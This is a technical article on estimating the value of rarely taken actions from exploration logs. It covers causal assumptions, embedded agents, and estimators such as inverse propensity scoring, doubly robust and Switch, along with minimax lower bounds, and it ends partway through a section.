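# Learning counterfactuals about one's own actions from sparse exploration data

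## The problem of valuing actions an agent almost never takes

An agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions sees only the outcome of the one it takes each time. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicks on it, but nothing about the headlines it did not show. An agent that nearly always takes the same action therefore gathers a lot of evidence about that action and hardly any about the others. The usual remedy is for the agent to occasionally pick an action at random and use those few trials to estimate the value of the actions it rarely takes.

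Such estimates can be wrong because there are too few trials. They can also be wrong because a random trial is a poor guide to what the agent would get by choosing the action on purpose, and more trials do not fix this. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have worked mostly on the first problem, while decision theorists have worked mostly on the second.

### Rounds, actions and rewards

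The standard model is the contextual bandit, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues describe in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*. In each round, the agent observes a situation, or context (for the news site, whatever it knows about the visitor), picks an action from a fixed set, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't see the rewards for the other actions. Online advertising and adaptive medical treatment both fit this model. Each reward depends only on the current context and action, so the model is simpler than general reinforcement learning, where an early action can affect much later rewards. To evaluate anything from old data, Dudík and colleagues also assume that contexts and rewards keep coming from the same distributions.

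A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, leave out the situations and treat a policy π as a list of probabilities, one for each action. Every action a has a mean reward r(a), its value, and the value of the policy is the weighted average

V(π) = Σ π(a) r(a).

A policy of always taking action B is therefore worth exactly r(B). Finding that value without running the policy is an example of off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy, the behaviour policy, to evaluate another, the target policy. An action's propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy takes it in a given situation.

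Suppose an agent has two actions, a usual one, A, and a rare one, B, both with rewards between 0 and 1. It plays 10,000 rounds. In 2% of them, the exploration rounds, it chooses A or B with equal probability, regardless of its estimates, and in the rest it takes A. B therefore has a propensity of 0.01, and the agent ends up with about 100 trials of B and 9,900 of A. A single reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average reward has a standard error of up to about 0.05 for B and 0.005 for A. If every reward is either 0 or 1, and the true mean rewards are 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, the agent has roughly a one in six chance of ranking A above B.

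The agent has even fewer trials of B in any particular situation. If one kind of visitor turns up in one round out of a hundred, the agent meets about 100 such visitors and, on average, tries B on one of them. The chance that it never tries B on any of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, requires every action of interest to have a propensity above zero in every situation of interest. The example satisfies this condition because B's propensity is 0.01 everywhere, but as the unlucky visitors show, a positive probability does not guarantee even one observation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes two ways of failing the condition. Under limited overlap, some actions that the target policy may take have zero probability in the data. Under deterministic logging, the behaviour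 policy takes one action with certainty, as an agent does when it stops exploring. Small propensities cause problems even when overlap holds. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that a reward model must then extrapolate, while inverse propensity scoring, which divides each reward by the propensity of the action that earned it, becomes unstable.

### Potential outcomes

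Statisticians use potential outcomes to ask what reward B would have brought in a round where the agent took A. Each round has two potential outcomes, the reward if the action is set to A and the reward if it is set to B, but the agent sees only the one for the action it took.

Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, uses an invented example to show how unobserved outcomes can be inferred from observed ones. Half of a group of hospitals adopt a prenatal programme. Newborn mortality is 2.3 per 1,000 births in the adopting hospitals and 2.6 in the others. The causal question requires four numbers, the mortality of each group with and without the programme, but the data contain only two. Consistency, discussed below, lets us treat the adopters' observed mortality as their mortality with the programme, and the other hospitals' as their mortality without it. Filling in the two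 missing numbers requires exchangeability, the assumption that the groups would have had the same mortality under the same treatment. That assumption is reasonable if a lottery decided which hospitals adopted the programme. Each group's observed figure can then fill in the other's missing one, which gives a reduction in mortality of 0.3 per 1,000.

Without overlap, there are no comparable cases from which to estimate an action's effect. Labrecque varies the example so that only tertiary hospitals (large referral centres) adopt the programme, and it has no effect there. A regression that adjusts for hospital type will still produce an estimate of zero, and a careless reader will apply it to the smaller hospitals that never tried the programme.

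The exploring agent's coin assigns actions at random, as the lottery does. Rounds in which it lands on B resemble the other rounds on average, so the 100 trials of B are a fair sample of the rewards B yields when a coin assigns it.

### Three questions about B

"What is B worth?" can mean at least three things:

- What would B pay on average if a coin assigned it?
- What would B pay on average in the rounds where the agent would choose it?
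- What would follow if the agent were the kind of agent that chooses B?

Exploration data can estimate an action's average reward when a coin decides whether to take it, with the precision that 100 trials allow. This average can mislead an agent that can choose when to take the action. Suppose A always yields a reward of 0.5, while B yields 0.8 in a tenth of situations and 0.3 in the rest. When assigned by coin, B averages 0.35 and looks worse than A. An agent that considers the situation would choose B only in the favourable tenth, and get 0.8 there. It can learn this from its log, but only about 10 of the 100 trials come from those situations.

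People who choose an action may also gain less from it than the average person would. In *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020) simulated a programme that encourages mothers to breastfeed and recorded each baby's weight at three months. Babies would weigh 165 grams more on average if every mother followed the programme than if none did. The average gain was 153 grams among mothers who chose to follow it and would have been 185 grams among those who declined, because mothers whose babies stood to gain most were less inclined to take part.

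Recording the situation does not solve the problem when the record omits what influences the agent's choice. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, noted that experiments and passive observation will then generally give different results. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example of a casino with two machines, where hidden factors influence both the machine a player leans towards and the payout. Each machine pays 0.15 to players who lean towards it and 0.45 to players who lean towards the other. Players lean each way half the time, so choosing by coin toss earns an average of 0.30 on either machine, and an experimenter would conclude that the choice does not matter. Yet a player earns 0.15 by following his inclination and 0.45 by going against it.

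Their remedy is to record the intended action before acting and to keep separate averages for each intention. They also prove that this gains nothing if no hidden factor affects both the intention and the reward. The remedy would not help the agent with 10,000 rounds, because that agent intends A every time and its log has no round in which it intended B and tried it.

The question about kinds of agent matters when the environment responds to the agent's dispositions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine someone applying to be a security guard whose interviewer is a superb judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a theft decided by a rare random draw, or may treat it as a one-off anomaly, but will reject an applicant with a settled readiness to steal. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical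 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls environments like this, in which rewards may depend directly on the policy, "policy-dependent". They include Newcomb-like problems, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice.

Suppose action B yields a reward of 0.9 when others expect the agent to take A, and 0.2 when they expect B. If the agent takes A in 99% of rounds, everyone expects A, so its trials of B average 0.9. The agent then switches to B, others come to expect B, and its reward drops to 0.2. Even a million exploration rounds before the switch would only have made the agent more confident in the 0.9 estimate.

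Within any one situation, the three answers agree if no unrecorded factor influences both the agent's inclination and the reward, and if the outcome depends on the action and not on the policy or reason behind it. An ordinary slot machine meets both conditions. When the situation varies, the agent must still compare actions within the same situation, as the favourable tenth shows.

### The consistency condition

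The requirement that the world respond to the act alone is a form of what statisticians call consistency. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* defines this for epidemiology as an exposure affecting a person in the same way regardless of how that person came to be exposed. Goetghebeur and colleagues say that the outcome must be the same whether a person chooses a treatment or simply receives it, and they doubt that their own example, breastfeeding, meets this condition. A mother who starts breastfeeding because someone else assigned her to may well stop at a different point from one who decided to start.

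*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that random assignment makes the groups comparable by design but does not guarantee consistency. Consistency fails when a treatment has unnoticed versions with different effects, or when one unit's treatment changes another's outcome. For the exploring agent, choosing B because of a coin flip and choosing B because it looked best are two versions of B, and all 100 of its trials are of the first version. Goetghebeur and colleagues discuss a weaker condition that concerns only averages. Under it, a causal estimate carries over to settings with the same mix of versions as the data, but that mix changes completely when the agent starts choosing B deliberately.

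An estimate from exploration data can be right even if the agent's reasons for exploring an action differ from the reasons it would have for choosing it. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) follows the epidemiologist VanderWeele in separating consistency from the stricter assumption that versions of a treatment never matter, and notes that versions can differ without biasing the result. For example, a vending machine dispenses the same can whether the customer pressed the button deliberately or by accident. Anyone who distrusts an exploration estimate because of this difference in reasons needs to explain how the agent's reasons affect the reward.

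This condition is hard to check. *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) states the individual version as a requirement that a person who would take the treatment anyway has the same outcome when forced to take it. No trial can verify this. The agent could test the version for averages by deliberately choosing B for a while and comparing the result with its exploration average, but it would then be running the policy it had hoped to evaluate without adopting it.

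### Agents that can predict themselves

A contextual bandit algorithm treats its own choice as an input from outside, as does AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating him. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about, so it can predict its own decision. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same sort of parts.

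This breaks an obvious way of valuing B. The agent would like to know the probability of a good outcome given that it takes B, which is

P(good outcome | B) = P(good outcome and B) / P(B).

If an agent knows its own program, and the program always outputs A, then P(B) is zero and conditioning on B requires dividing zero by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conclude that such an agent cannot find its best action by conditioning.

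One option is to require that P(B) never be zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), whose agents predict their own actions along with everything else, assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history, continued by any action, has positive probability. Including a single hypothesis on which everything happens uniformly at random is enough to ensure this. The formula then has a value, but that value may not be useful. If the random hypothesis is the only one under which the agent ever takes B, conditioning on B makes the agent certain that this hypothesis is true, so it predicts that every outcome of B is equally likely.

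Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is nearly sure to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck its circuits. When it supposes that it takes the best action, it infers that it is damaged and would pay a lot for a reset, so the best action looks bad. Like the hidden factors in the casino, the cosmic rays influence both the choice and the outcome.

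A coin toss is a far better source of uncertainty because it doesn't depend on whether the agent is working properly. But the agent must not be able to predict whether the toss will make it explore. The forum post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes an agent that can infer this from its observations. In the example with 10,000 rounds, an agent that knows nothing about the coming round gives B a probability of 0.01. Once it learns that it won't explore in that round, the probability is zero again, and so is the denominator. The post's motivating case is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. Demski and Garrabrant raise a related worry that an agent that can recognize exploration rounds may treat them as a separate case and never apply what it learns from them to the rounds in which it chooses its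 own action.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, so it can establish that no estimator does better than a certain error. But a particular agent may not meet those assumptions, which often include consistency without stating it. In the model that Ma and colleagues use, the reward's distribution depends only on the action, which rules out the security guard's predicament. A thought experiment can refute a general claim with one coherent case. The guard's case refutes the idea that exploration always reveals what a choice is worth, but it doesn't show how often real agents meet such an interviewer.

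In a simulation, the researcher generates all the potential outcomes, so estimates can be checked against the true effects. Goetghebeur and colleagues calculated their true effects from five million simulated observations, but those effects describe simulated mothers. Logs of deployed systems record real behaviour, but usually can't be used to check an estimate because the target policy never ran. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses an exception, a sample of about 10,000 recommendations from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had run both a uniformly random policy and one that learned from clicks. The learning policy's actual click rate was 0.00420. The direct method, which relies on a model of the rewards, gave a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excluded the actual rate. The intervals from inverse propensity scoring and related methods contained the actual rate but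 were about twenty times as wide.

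## Theorems on reweighting and the variance of rare actions

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives the right answer on average, but its variance grows as the action being evaluated becomes rarer, which is why its intervals were so wide on the ZOZOTOWN data.

### From survey sampling to logged actions

The method comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) dealt with samples in which some members of the population are more likely to appear than others. Its solution, as described in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023), was to weight each sampled member by the inverse of its inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. If member k has value Y(k) and inclusion probability p(k), the estimated population total is the sum of Y(k)/p(k) over the sample. A sampled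 member that had a 1% chance of selection therefore counts as 100 members. The estimate is right on average as long as the statistician knows the probabilities and none is zero.

For the exploring agent, the population consists of its n rounds. The value attached to round i is the reward that B would bring in that round, and the exploration coin decides which of these rewards the agent sees. Dividing the estimated total by n gives the IPS estimate of what B is worth:

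IPS = (1/n) Σ I(i) R(i) / p(i),

where I(i) is 1 if the agent took B in round i and 0 otherwise, R(i) is the reward, and p(i) is B's propensity. For other target policies, 1/p(i) becomes a weight w(i), the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's.

To show that IPS is unbiased, let p be the same in every round and let μ be B's mean reward. The agent takes B with probability p, and the round then contributes R/p, which averages μ/p. Otherwise the round contributes 0. The expected contribution is therefore p × μ/p = μ, so the average of n such contributions also has expectation μ.

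The proof assumes only that the coin is independent of anything that affects the rewards, and it doesn't require a model of them. μ is B's value when a coin assigns it, so IPS would still average 0.9 in the earlier example where the payoff depends on what others expect.

### The variance for one rare action

The square of a round's contribution is R²/p² with probability p and zero otherwise, so it averages E[R²]/p. Subtracting the squared mean and dividing by the number of rounds gives

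Var(IPS) = (E[R²]/p − μ²) / n.

Suppose B's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that E[R²] and μ are both 0.5. With 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, B is tried about 100 times. The IPS estimate, which uses the exact propensity, has variance (50 − 0.25)/10,000 and a standard error of about 0.07. The plain average of the same trials ignores the propensity but has a smaller standard error, about 0.05.

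Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, explain the difference by splitting the variance into two parts. For a single action, with σ² as the variance of its reward, the split is

E[R²]/p − μ² = σ²/p + μ²(1 − p)/p.

The first part comes from noise in the rewards and the second from chance variation in how often the agent tries B. Here they are almost equal, at 25 and 24.75. If the coin picks B 120 times instead of 100, IPS still divides by 0.01 and so overstates B's value by about a fifth. Li and colleagues show that the plain average is the same formula with the observed frequency, here 0.012, in place of the true propensity. This substitution removes nearly all of the second part. Since the second part can be many times larger than the first, they conclude that IPS can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible estimator, a standard the next section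 defines.

The same chance variation in the number of trials can push the IPS estimate outside the range of possible rewards. In the example, each trial of B adds R/100 to the estimate. If B's reward were always 1, the estimate would be the number of trials divided by 100, which would exceed 1 nearly half the time.

At p = 0.0001 the estimate is nearly useless. In 10,000 rounds the agent tries B once on average, and with probability 37% it never tries B. The standard error of IPS is about 0.71. Each trial now adds its full reward to the estimate, so the estimate equals the number of rewarded trials, which is 0 with probability 61%, 1 with probability 30%, and 2 or more with probability 9%. The true value is 0.5, so the estimate is always off by at least 0.5. An agent that ignored the log and guessed 0.5 would never be off by more than that, whatever B's true value.

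IPS sometimes beats the plain average. In *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators*, Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017) write IPS as the plain average multiplied by the actual number of trials over the expected number. This shrinks the estimate when trials are few, which is when the average is least reliable. They show that IPS is close to optimal when the noise is large compared with the mean reward, and that the plain average is optimal when rewards have no noise, provided the agent has tried every action at least once. Suppose B gets a click one time in a hundred and the expected number of trials is five. The typical error is then about 0.045 for IPS and 0.050 for the plain average. Both errors are several times the click rate itself, so the advantage matters little.

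### Basu's elephant

Basu (1971) gives the classic example of an unbiased but useless estimator. In *The Circus Example*, a circus owner needs a rough total weight for his 50 elephants and wants to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a deliberate choice cannot give an unbiased estimate. They agree to draw the elephant at random instead, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4900 for each of the other 49.

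The draw picks Sambo, and the owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 to estimate the weight of the herd. The statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which is Sambo's weight times 100/99. This implies that the whole herd weighs only about one per cent more than Sambo. Had they drawn Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The estimator is still unbiased. Suppose that every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is then 4.04 tonnes with probability 99% and 19,600 tonnes with probability 1%, so its mean is 200 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the true total in every possible sample. The same is true of the IPS estimate for the agent that expects a single trial of B.

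Horvitz–Thompson estimates vary little when each elephant's probability of being sampled is proportional to its weight. Basu chose an extreme design in which the probabilities are unrelated to weight. But an exploring agent is in much the same position, because it sets its propensities by what it already prefers, and the rare action may be worth as much as the usual one.

### Self-normalised weights

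The statistician Jaroslav Hájek had a reply to Basu, which Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount. It was to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the known size of the population. In the notation for logged actions,

self-normalised IPS = Σ w(i) R(i) / Σ w(i).

When the sample is a single elephant, the sampling weight cancels, and the estimated total is 50 times that elephant's body weight. When an agent evaluates "always B" and has chosen B with constant propensity, all of B's trials have the same sampling weight, so the formula reduces to the average of their rewards. This lowers the standard error from 0.07 to 0.05 and keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards.

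The drawback is a bias that disappears as the log grows. If the agent never tries B, the formula is zero divided by zero, and many implementations then return zero. In 10,000 rounds, this practically never happens at p = 0.01, but at p = 0.0001 it happens 37% of the time and makes the estimate about 0.18 too low on average.

A self-normalised estimate differs from a plain average when the propensity varies. Suppose the agent explores more in some situations, so that B's propensity is 0.1 in half of the rounds and 0.01 in the other half. B gives a reward of 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.8 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, so its overall mean is 0.5. A log of 10,000 rounds will hold about 500 trials of B from the first half and 50 from the second, and their plain average is about 0.75. Weighting the trials by 10 and 100 respectively gives the two halves about equal total weight and brings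 the estimate to about 0.5.

Unequal weights waste data, because the estimate leans on the few trials with large ones. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ w(i))² / Σ w(i)².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted trials that would give about the same precision. In the example, the weights of the 550 trials sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 550,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 550,000, or about 182, and the standard error is about 0.037.

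The effective sample size can be large even when the data are poor. If the second propensity is lowered from 0.01 to 0.0001, there is a 61% chance that the agent never tries B in that half of its rounds. The effective sample size is then about 500 and the estimate about 0.8. The only warning sign is that the weights add up to about 5,000 instead of about 10,000. If the agent does try B once in that half, that trial has a weight of 10,000. The effective sample size drops to about 2, and the estimate is near 0.93 if the trial was rewarded and near 0.27 if it was not.

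Self-normalisation helps more when the mean reward μ is further from zero, because the variance it removes grows with μ². Datta and Polson simulated samples of 100 from a population of 1,000 types, with inclusion probabilities spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99. When the types' mean outcomes lay between 0.6 and 0.9, the mean squared error was 0.031 for Horvitz–Thompson and 0.007 for Hájek's version. When they lay between 0.1 and 0.4, the errors were 0.012 and 0.007. In simulations from *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalisation reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, but elsewhere it made little difference or slightly increased it.

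Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare it with another correction, which subtracts a constant baseline β from each reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

β + (1/n) Σ w(i) (R(i) − β).

This estimator is unbiased for any fixed β, because the weights average 1. Jeunen and Gupta prove that in large samples self-normalisation behaves like this estimator with β set to the target policy's true value, and that the best baseline is Cov(w, wR)/Var(w), which always does at least as well. For a single action with constant propensity, the two baselines are equal. In the example with propensities of 0.1 and 0.01, self-normalisation and plain IPS, which amounts to a baseline of zero, both have a standard error of 0.037. The best baseline, 0.25, lowers it to 0.032. In practice the agent has to estimate the best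 baseline from the same log, which introduces a small bias, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples.

### Clipping

Clipping limits how much any one trial can count. The estimator replaces each weight above a chosen cap M with M itself:

clipped IPS = (1/n) Σ min(w(i), M) R(i).

In the log where B's propensity is 0.1 in half of the rounds and 0.0001 in the other half, with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 as before, unclipped IPS has a standard error of about 0.32. Capping the weights at 100 reduces the standard error to 0.02 but makes the estimate 0.10 too low on average, so the typical error falls to about a third of its unclipped value.

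When rewards are never negative, clipping always biases the estimate downwards. It in effect treats B as worth almost nothing wherever the agent has hardly tried it. This did little harm in the example because B was worth only 0.2 in those situations. If B had been worth 0.9 there, the clipped estimate would have been about 0.45 too low, and the agent could not have detected the error from a log with only half an expected trial of B in those situations. Clipping is useless when the propensity is the same everywhere, because it only scales the estimate down, so that a cap of 50 on weights of 100 halves it.

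Dudík and colleagues make a similar trade-off for a target policy that learns as it goes. Their method replays the log and keeps each recorded round with a probability proportional to the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by its propensity. Keeping more rounds than strict proportionality allows gives longer simulated histories but distorts them. If the distortion affects at most a fraction ε of the probability in any round, the total reward over T rounds is off by at most T(T + 1)/2 × ε/(1 − ε). The bound grows with the square of T because an error in an early round changes what the policy learns from then on.

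### The direct method

The direct method does without weights. It fits a model q(x, a) that predicts the reward of action a in situation x, then averages the predictions for B over all the situations in the log:

direct estimate = (1/n) Σ q(x(i), B).

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that the variance of this estimate has no term divided by p. An agent that rarely takes B still gets an imprecise estimate, because their result assumes the model is fixed before the evaluation, while the agent has to fit its model to its own trials of B. If there are no situations to distinguish, the fitted model is the average of those trials, and its standard error is 0.05 because there are only 100 of them.

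The bias of the direct method is the model's average error, and collecting more rounds need not reduce it. In the example with propensities of 0.1 and 0.01, a model that ignores the situation estimates B's value at about 0.75 however long the log becomes, but the true value is 0.5. Dudík and colleagues note that the model is fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate in the cases that matter least for evaluating that policy. The exploring agent faces this problem if its model shares parameters between the two actions, because the model will mostly fit the 9,900 trials of A.

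### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses B's trials to correct them:

DR = (1/n) Σ [ q(x(i), B) + I(i) (R(i) − q(x(i), B)) / p(i) ].

Dudík and colleagues trace this form to a 1976 survey statistics paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. De Waal and Scholtus cite the same paper for the generalized regression estimator, which is now widely used in official statistics.

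Let Δ be the model's error in a situation, and let δ be 1 minus the true propensity divided by the one used in the formula. The bias of each estimator is then the average, over situations, of

- Δ for the direct method,
- μδ for IPS, where μ is B's mean reward in that situation,
- Δδ for the doubly robust estimator.

If the model is off by 0.1, δ is 0.1 and B is worth 0.5, the bias is 0.1 for the model alone, 0.05 for reweighting alone and 0.01 for the doubly robust estimator. An agent that randomizes its own exploration knows its propensities exactly, so δ is zero and the doubly robust estimator is unbiased even with a terrible model. Dudík and colleagues, in their work on policies that learn, mention that the model can predict 0.5 everywhere. For such an agent, a better model only reduces the variance.

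With known propensities, the variance is

Var(DR) = ( E[σ²/p] + Var[μ(x)] + E[Δ²(1 − p)/p] ) / n.

The first term is reward noise, the second is variation in B's value between situations, and the third comes from the model's errors. IPS has the same first two terms, but its third has μ² in place of Δ², which is what Δ² becomes if the model predicts zero everywhere. A perfect model therefore removes the third term but leaves the first unchanged. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) make the same comparison in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* and conclude that the doubly robust estimator still has a large variance when there are many actions.

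In the running example, a perfect model reduces the standard error from 0.07 to 0.05 at p = 0.01, and from 0.71 to 0.50 at p = 0.0001. A model that is off by 0.2 reduces it to 0.054 at p = 0.01. So a roughly correct model provides most of the gain, and no model removes the noise term. If B's rewards are 0 or 1 at even odds, the agent needs about 2,500 trials of B to estimate its value with a standard error of 0.01. That takes 250,000 rounds at p = 0.01 and 25 million at p = 0.0001. If B's reward had no noise, one trial in each situation would be enough.

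The circus example shows the effect of both terms. Suppose that the old records put every elephant at 4 tonnes and that each has since gained 0.1 tonnes, so the true total is 205 tonnes. Using the records as the model, the statistician divides the weighed elephant's gain by its selection probability and adds the result to the old total of 200 tonnes. If the draw picks Sambo, the estimate is 200.1 tonnes, which is close to the true total. If it picks any other elephant, the estimate is 690 tonnes, because he multiplies the 0.1-tonne gain by 4,900.

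If a model is perfect, correcting it with noisy data only adds error. In the running example, such a model would give B's exact value on its own, and the correction would add a standard error of 0.05. But an agent can't tell from the model alone that it is perfect, so it accepts the added noise in order not to have to trust the model. The Switch estimator, discussed in the next section, avoids some of this noise by relying on the model alone wherever the weights are too large.

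Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by revealing the loss for one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method, with a linear model, had by far the largest bias. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had a smaller error. Reweighting was easy here because each dataset had between 4 and 26 labels, all equally likely to be chosen, so no propensity fell below about 0.04.

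Trials of similar actions can also help. Suppose B is one of ten rare actions of the same kind, each with a propensity of 0.001. Shimizu and Forastiere build on an estimator that weights by an action's features instead of its identity. With that estimator, the agent would use all ten actions' trials, with weights of 100 instead of 1,000, and the noise term would fall by a factor of ten. The estimate is unbiased if an action's features capture everything about it that affects the reward. Shimizu and Forastiere's own estimator adds a reward model, and is unbiased if either the features or the model is adequate.

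### Logs from several behaviour policies

An agent often has data from more than one behaviour policy, for instance because it changed its exploration rate. Naive IPS pools all the rounds and divides each reward by the action's propensity at the time. This estimator is unbiased, but Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) found in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* that throwing away part of the data can make it more accurate.

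Their example has two equally common situations and two actions. In each situation, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives a reward of 1. The target policy picks the better action with probability 0.8. One behaviour policy picks it with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, and each has recorded one round. The variance of naive IPS is 64.27 using both rounds, but 4.27 using only the round from the first behaviour policy, which is closer to the target.

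A single round from the dissimilar policy has a variance of 252.81, because IPS divides the most important reward by 0.2. Naive IPS gives both rounds equal weight, so its variance is (252.81 + 4.27)/4 = 64.27. Dropping the noisy round reduces the variance to 4.27. In general, if the two logs have n₁ and n₂ rounds with per-round variances v₁ and v₂, discarding the first log helps whenever v₁/v₂ exceeds 2 + n₁/n₂.

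The exploring agent can easily meet this condition. Suppose it records 10,000 rounds with a propensity of 0.01 for B, then another 10,000 with a propensity of 0.0001. Naive IPS has a standard error of about 0.36 on the full log, compared with 0.07 on the first half alone. The second half contributes about one trial of B. That trial is as informative about B as any other, but naive IPS gives it 100 times the weight of a trial from the first half, and if it yields a reward, it raises the estimate by 0.5. Exploration that fades gradually creates the same problem in every round, which a later section addresses.

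Better weighting removes the need to discard data. The balanced estimator divides each reward by the action's average propensity across all the logs, so that every trial of B counts equally. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of naive IPS. Nedelec and colleagues prove the same result and call the estimator fused importance sampling. For the exploring agent, it gives a standard error of 0.070, marginally lower than the first half alone gives. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 1, its variance is 12.43, so the agent would still do better to drop the bad round. The weighted estimator of Agarwal and colleagues instead gives each log a weight inversely proportional to its variance per round. In that example, the weights are 2% for the bad round and 98% for the good one, and the variance is 4.19.

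The same pattern appeared in the exact variances for policies trained on three public datasets. Discarding a log helped most when it was small and came from a policy very unlike the target. Of the two better estimators, the weighted one did better when the behaviour policies differed greatly, and the balanced one when they were similar. The weighted estimator requires the variances, which an agent has to estimate from its logs, and those estimates will be poor with only a handful of trials of B.

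The balanced estimator also helps when an agent has stopped exploring. Naive IPS is unbiased only if every behaviour policy sometimes takes B. If the agent never took B in the second half of its log, those rounds add nothing to the sum but still count in the average, so the estimate is half of B's value. The balanced estimator divides by the average propensity of 0.005 and stays unbiased, because it only requires that B had some chance of being taken in at least one of the logs.

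## Theorems on what no estimator can recover from few trials

Better weighting makes good use of the trials an agent has, but it cannot make up for trials the agent never ran. A minimax lower bound measures this limit. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest mean squared error over all the reward distributions the problem allows. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve, so a lower bound on it applies to the worst-case error of every possible estimator.

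### Two worlds that produce the same log

Suppose B always pays 0 in one world and always pays 1 in another, and the worlds are otherwise identical. A log without any trial of B is equally likely in both, so any estimate based on it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. With a propensity of 0.0001 and 10,000 rounds, 37% of logs contain no trial of B. The worst-case squared error is therefore at least 0.37 × 0.25, or about 0.09, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.30. Li and colleagues prove one of the two parts of their lower bound this way.

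If the agent does try B a few times, the argument needs two worlds that are harder to tell apart. Let B pay 1 with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.5 + δ in the other, and 0 otherwise. The rounds in which the agent takes A look the same in both, so only trials of B carry evidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly data distinguish two distributions, is at most 4δ² per trial, or 4npδ² over n rounds with propensity p. Le Cam's inequality, which Ma and colleagues use for their bound, then gives

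worst-case squared error ≥ (1/8) δ² exp(−4npδ²).

This holds for every δ up to 0.5, so we can choose the one that gives the strongest bound. If δ is large, the trials soon reveal which world the agent is in. If δ is small, confusing the two worlds does little harm. The best choice is δ² = 1/(4np), which makes the bound about 0.0115/(np). When np is below 1, that choice would push δ above 0.5, so δ stays at 0.5 and the bound stays roughly constant. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case squared error is therefore at least

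min(1, 1/(np)),

where np is the expected number of trials of B. More rounds help only through the trials of B they bring.

The constant in this bound is loose. With 100 expected trials, it rules out only typical errors below about 0.011. For rewards of 0 or 1, a textbook result gives the exact limit. After m trials, the smallest typical error that any estimator can guarantee is 1/(2(1 + √m)), which is 0.5 with no trials, 0.25 with one and 0.045 with 100. The plain average of 100 trials has a typical error of up to 0.05, so no estimator can guarantee much better. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes at least 2,401 trials, and the plain average needs 2,500.

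### The Switch estimator

A target policy may use several actions, some much rarer in the log than others. The Switch estimator, which Ma and colleagues take from earlier work, splits the actions into two groups. It uses plain averages for a set S of actions and inverse propensity scoring for the rest. If π is the target policy and b(a) is the propensity of action a, the mean squared error is at most

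3 × [ π(S)² + (1/n) Σ π(a)²/b(a) ],

where π(S) is the target policy's total probability of taking an action in S, and the sum runs over the actions outside S.

The term π(S)² is a squared bias. The agent may have no trials of the actions in S, and its errors on them may all have the same sign, so they add up before squaring. The sum is the variance of the reweighted estimate for the actions outside S, where errors of opposite sign tend to cancel. Moving an action into S removes its variance but increases the possible bias.

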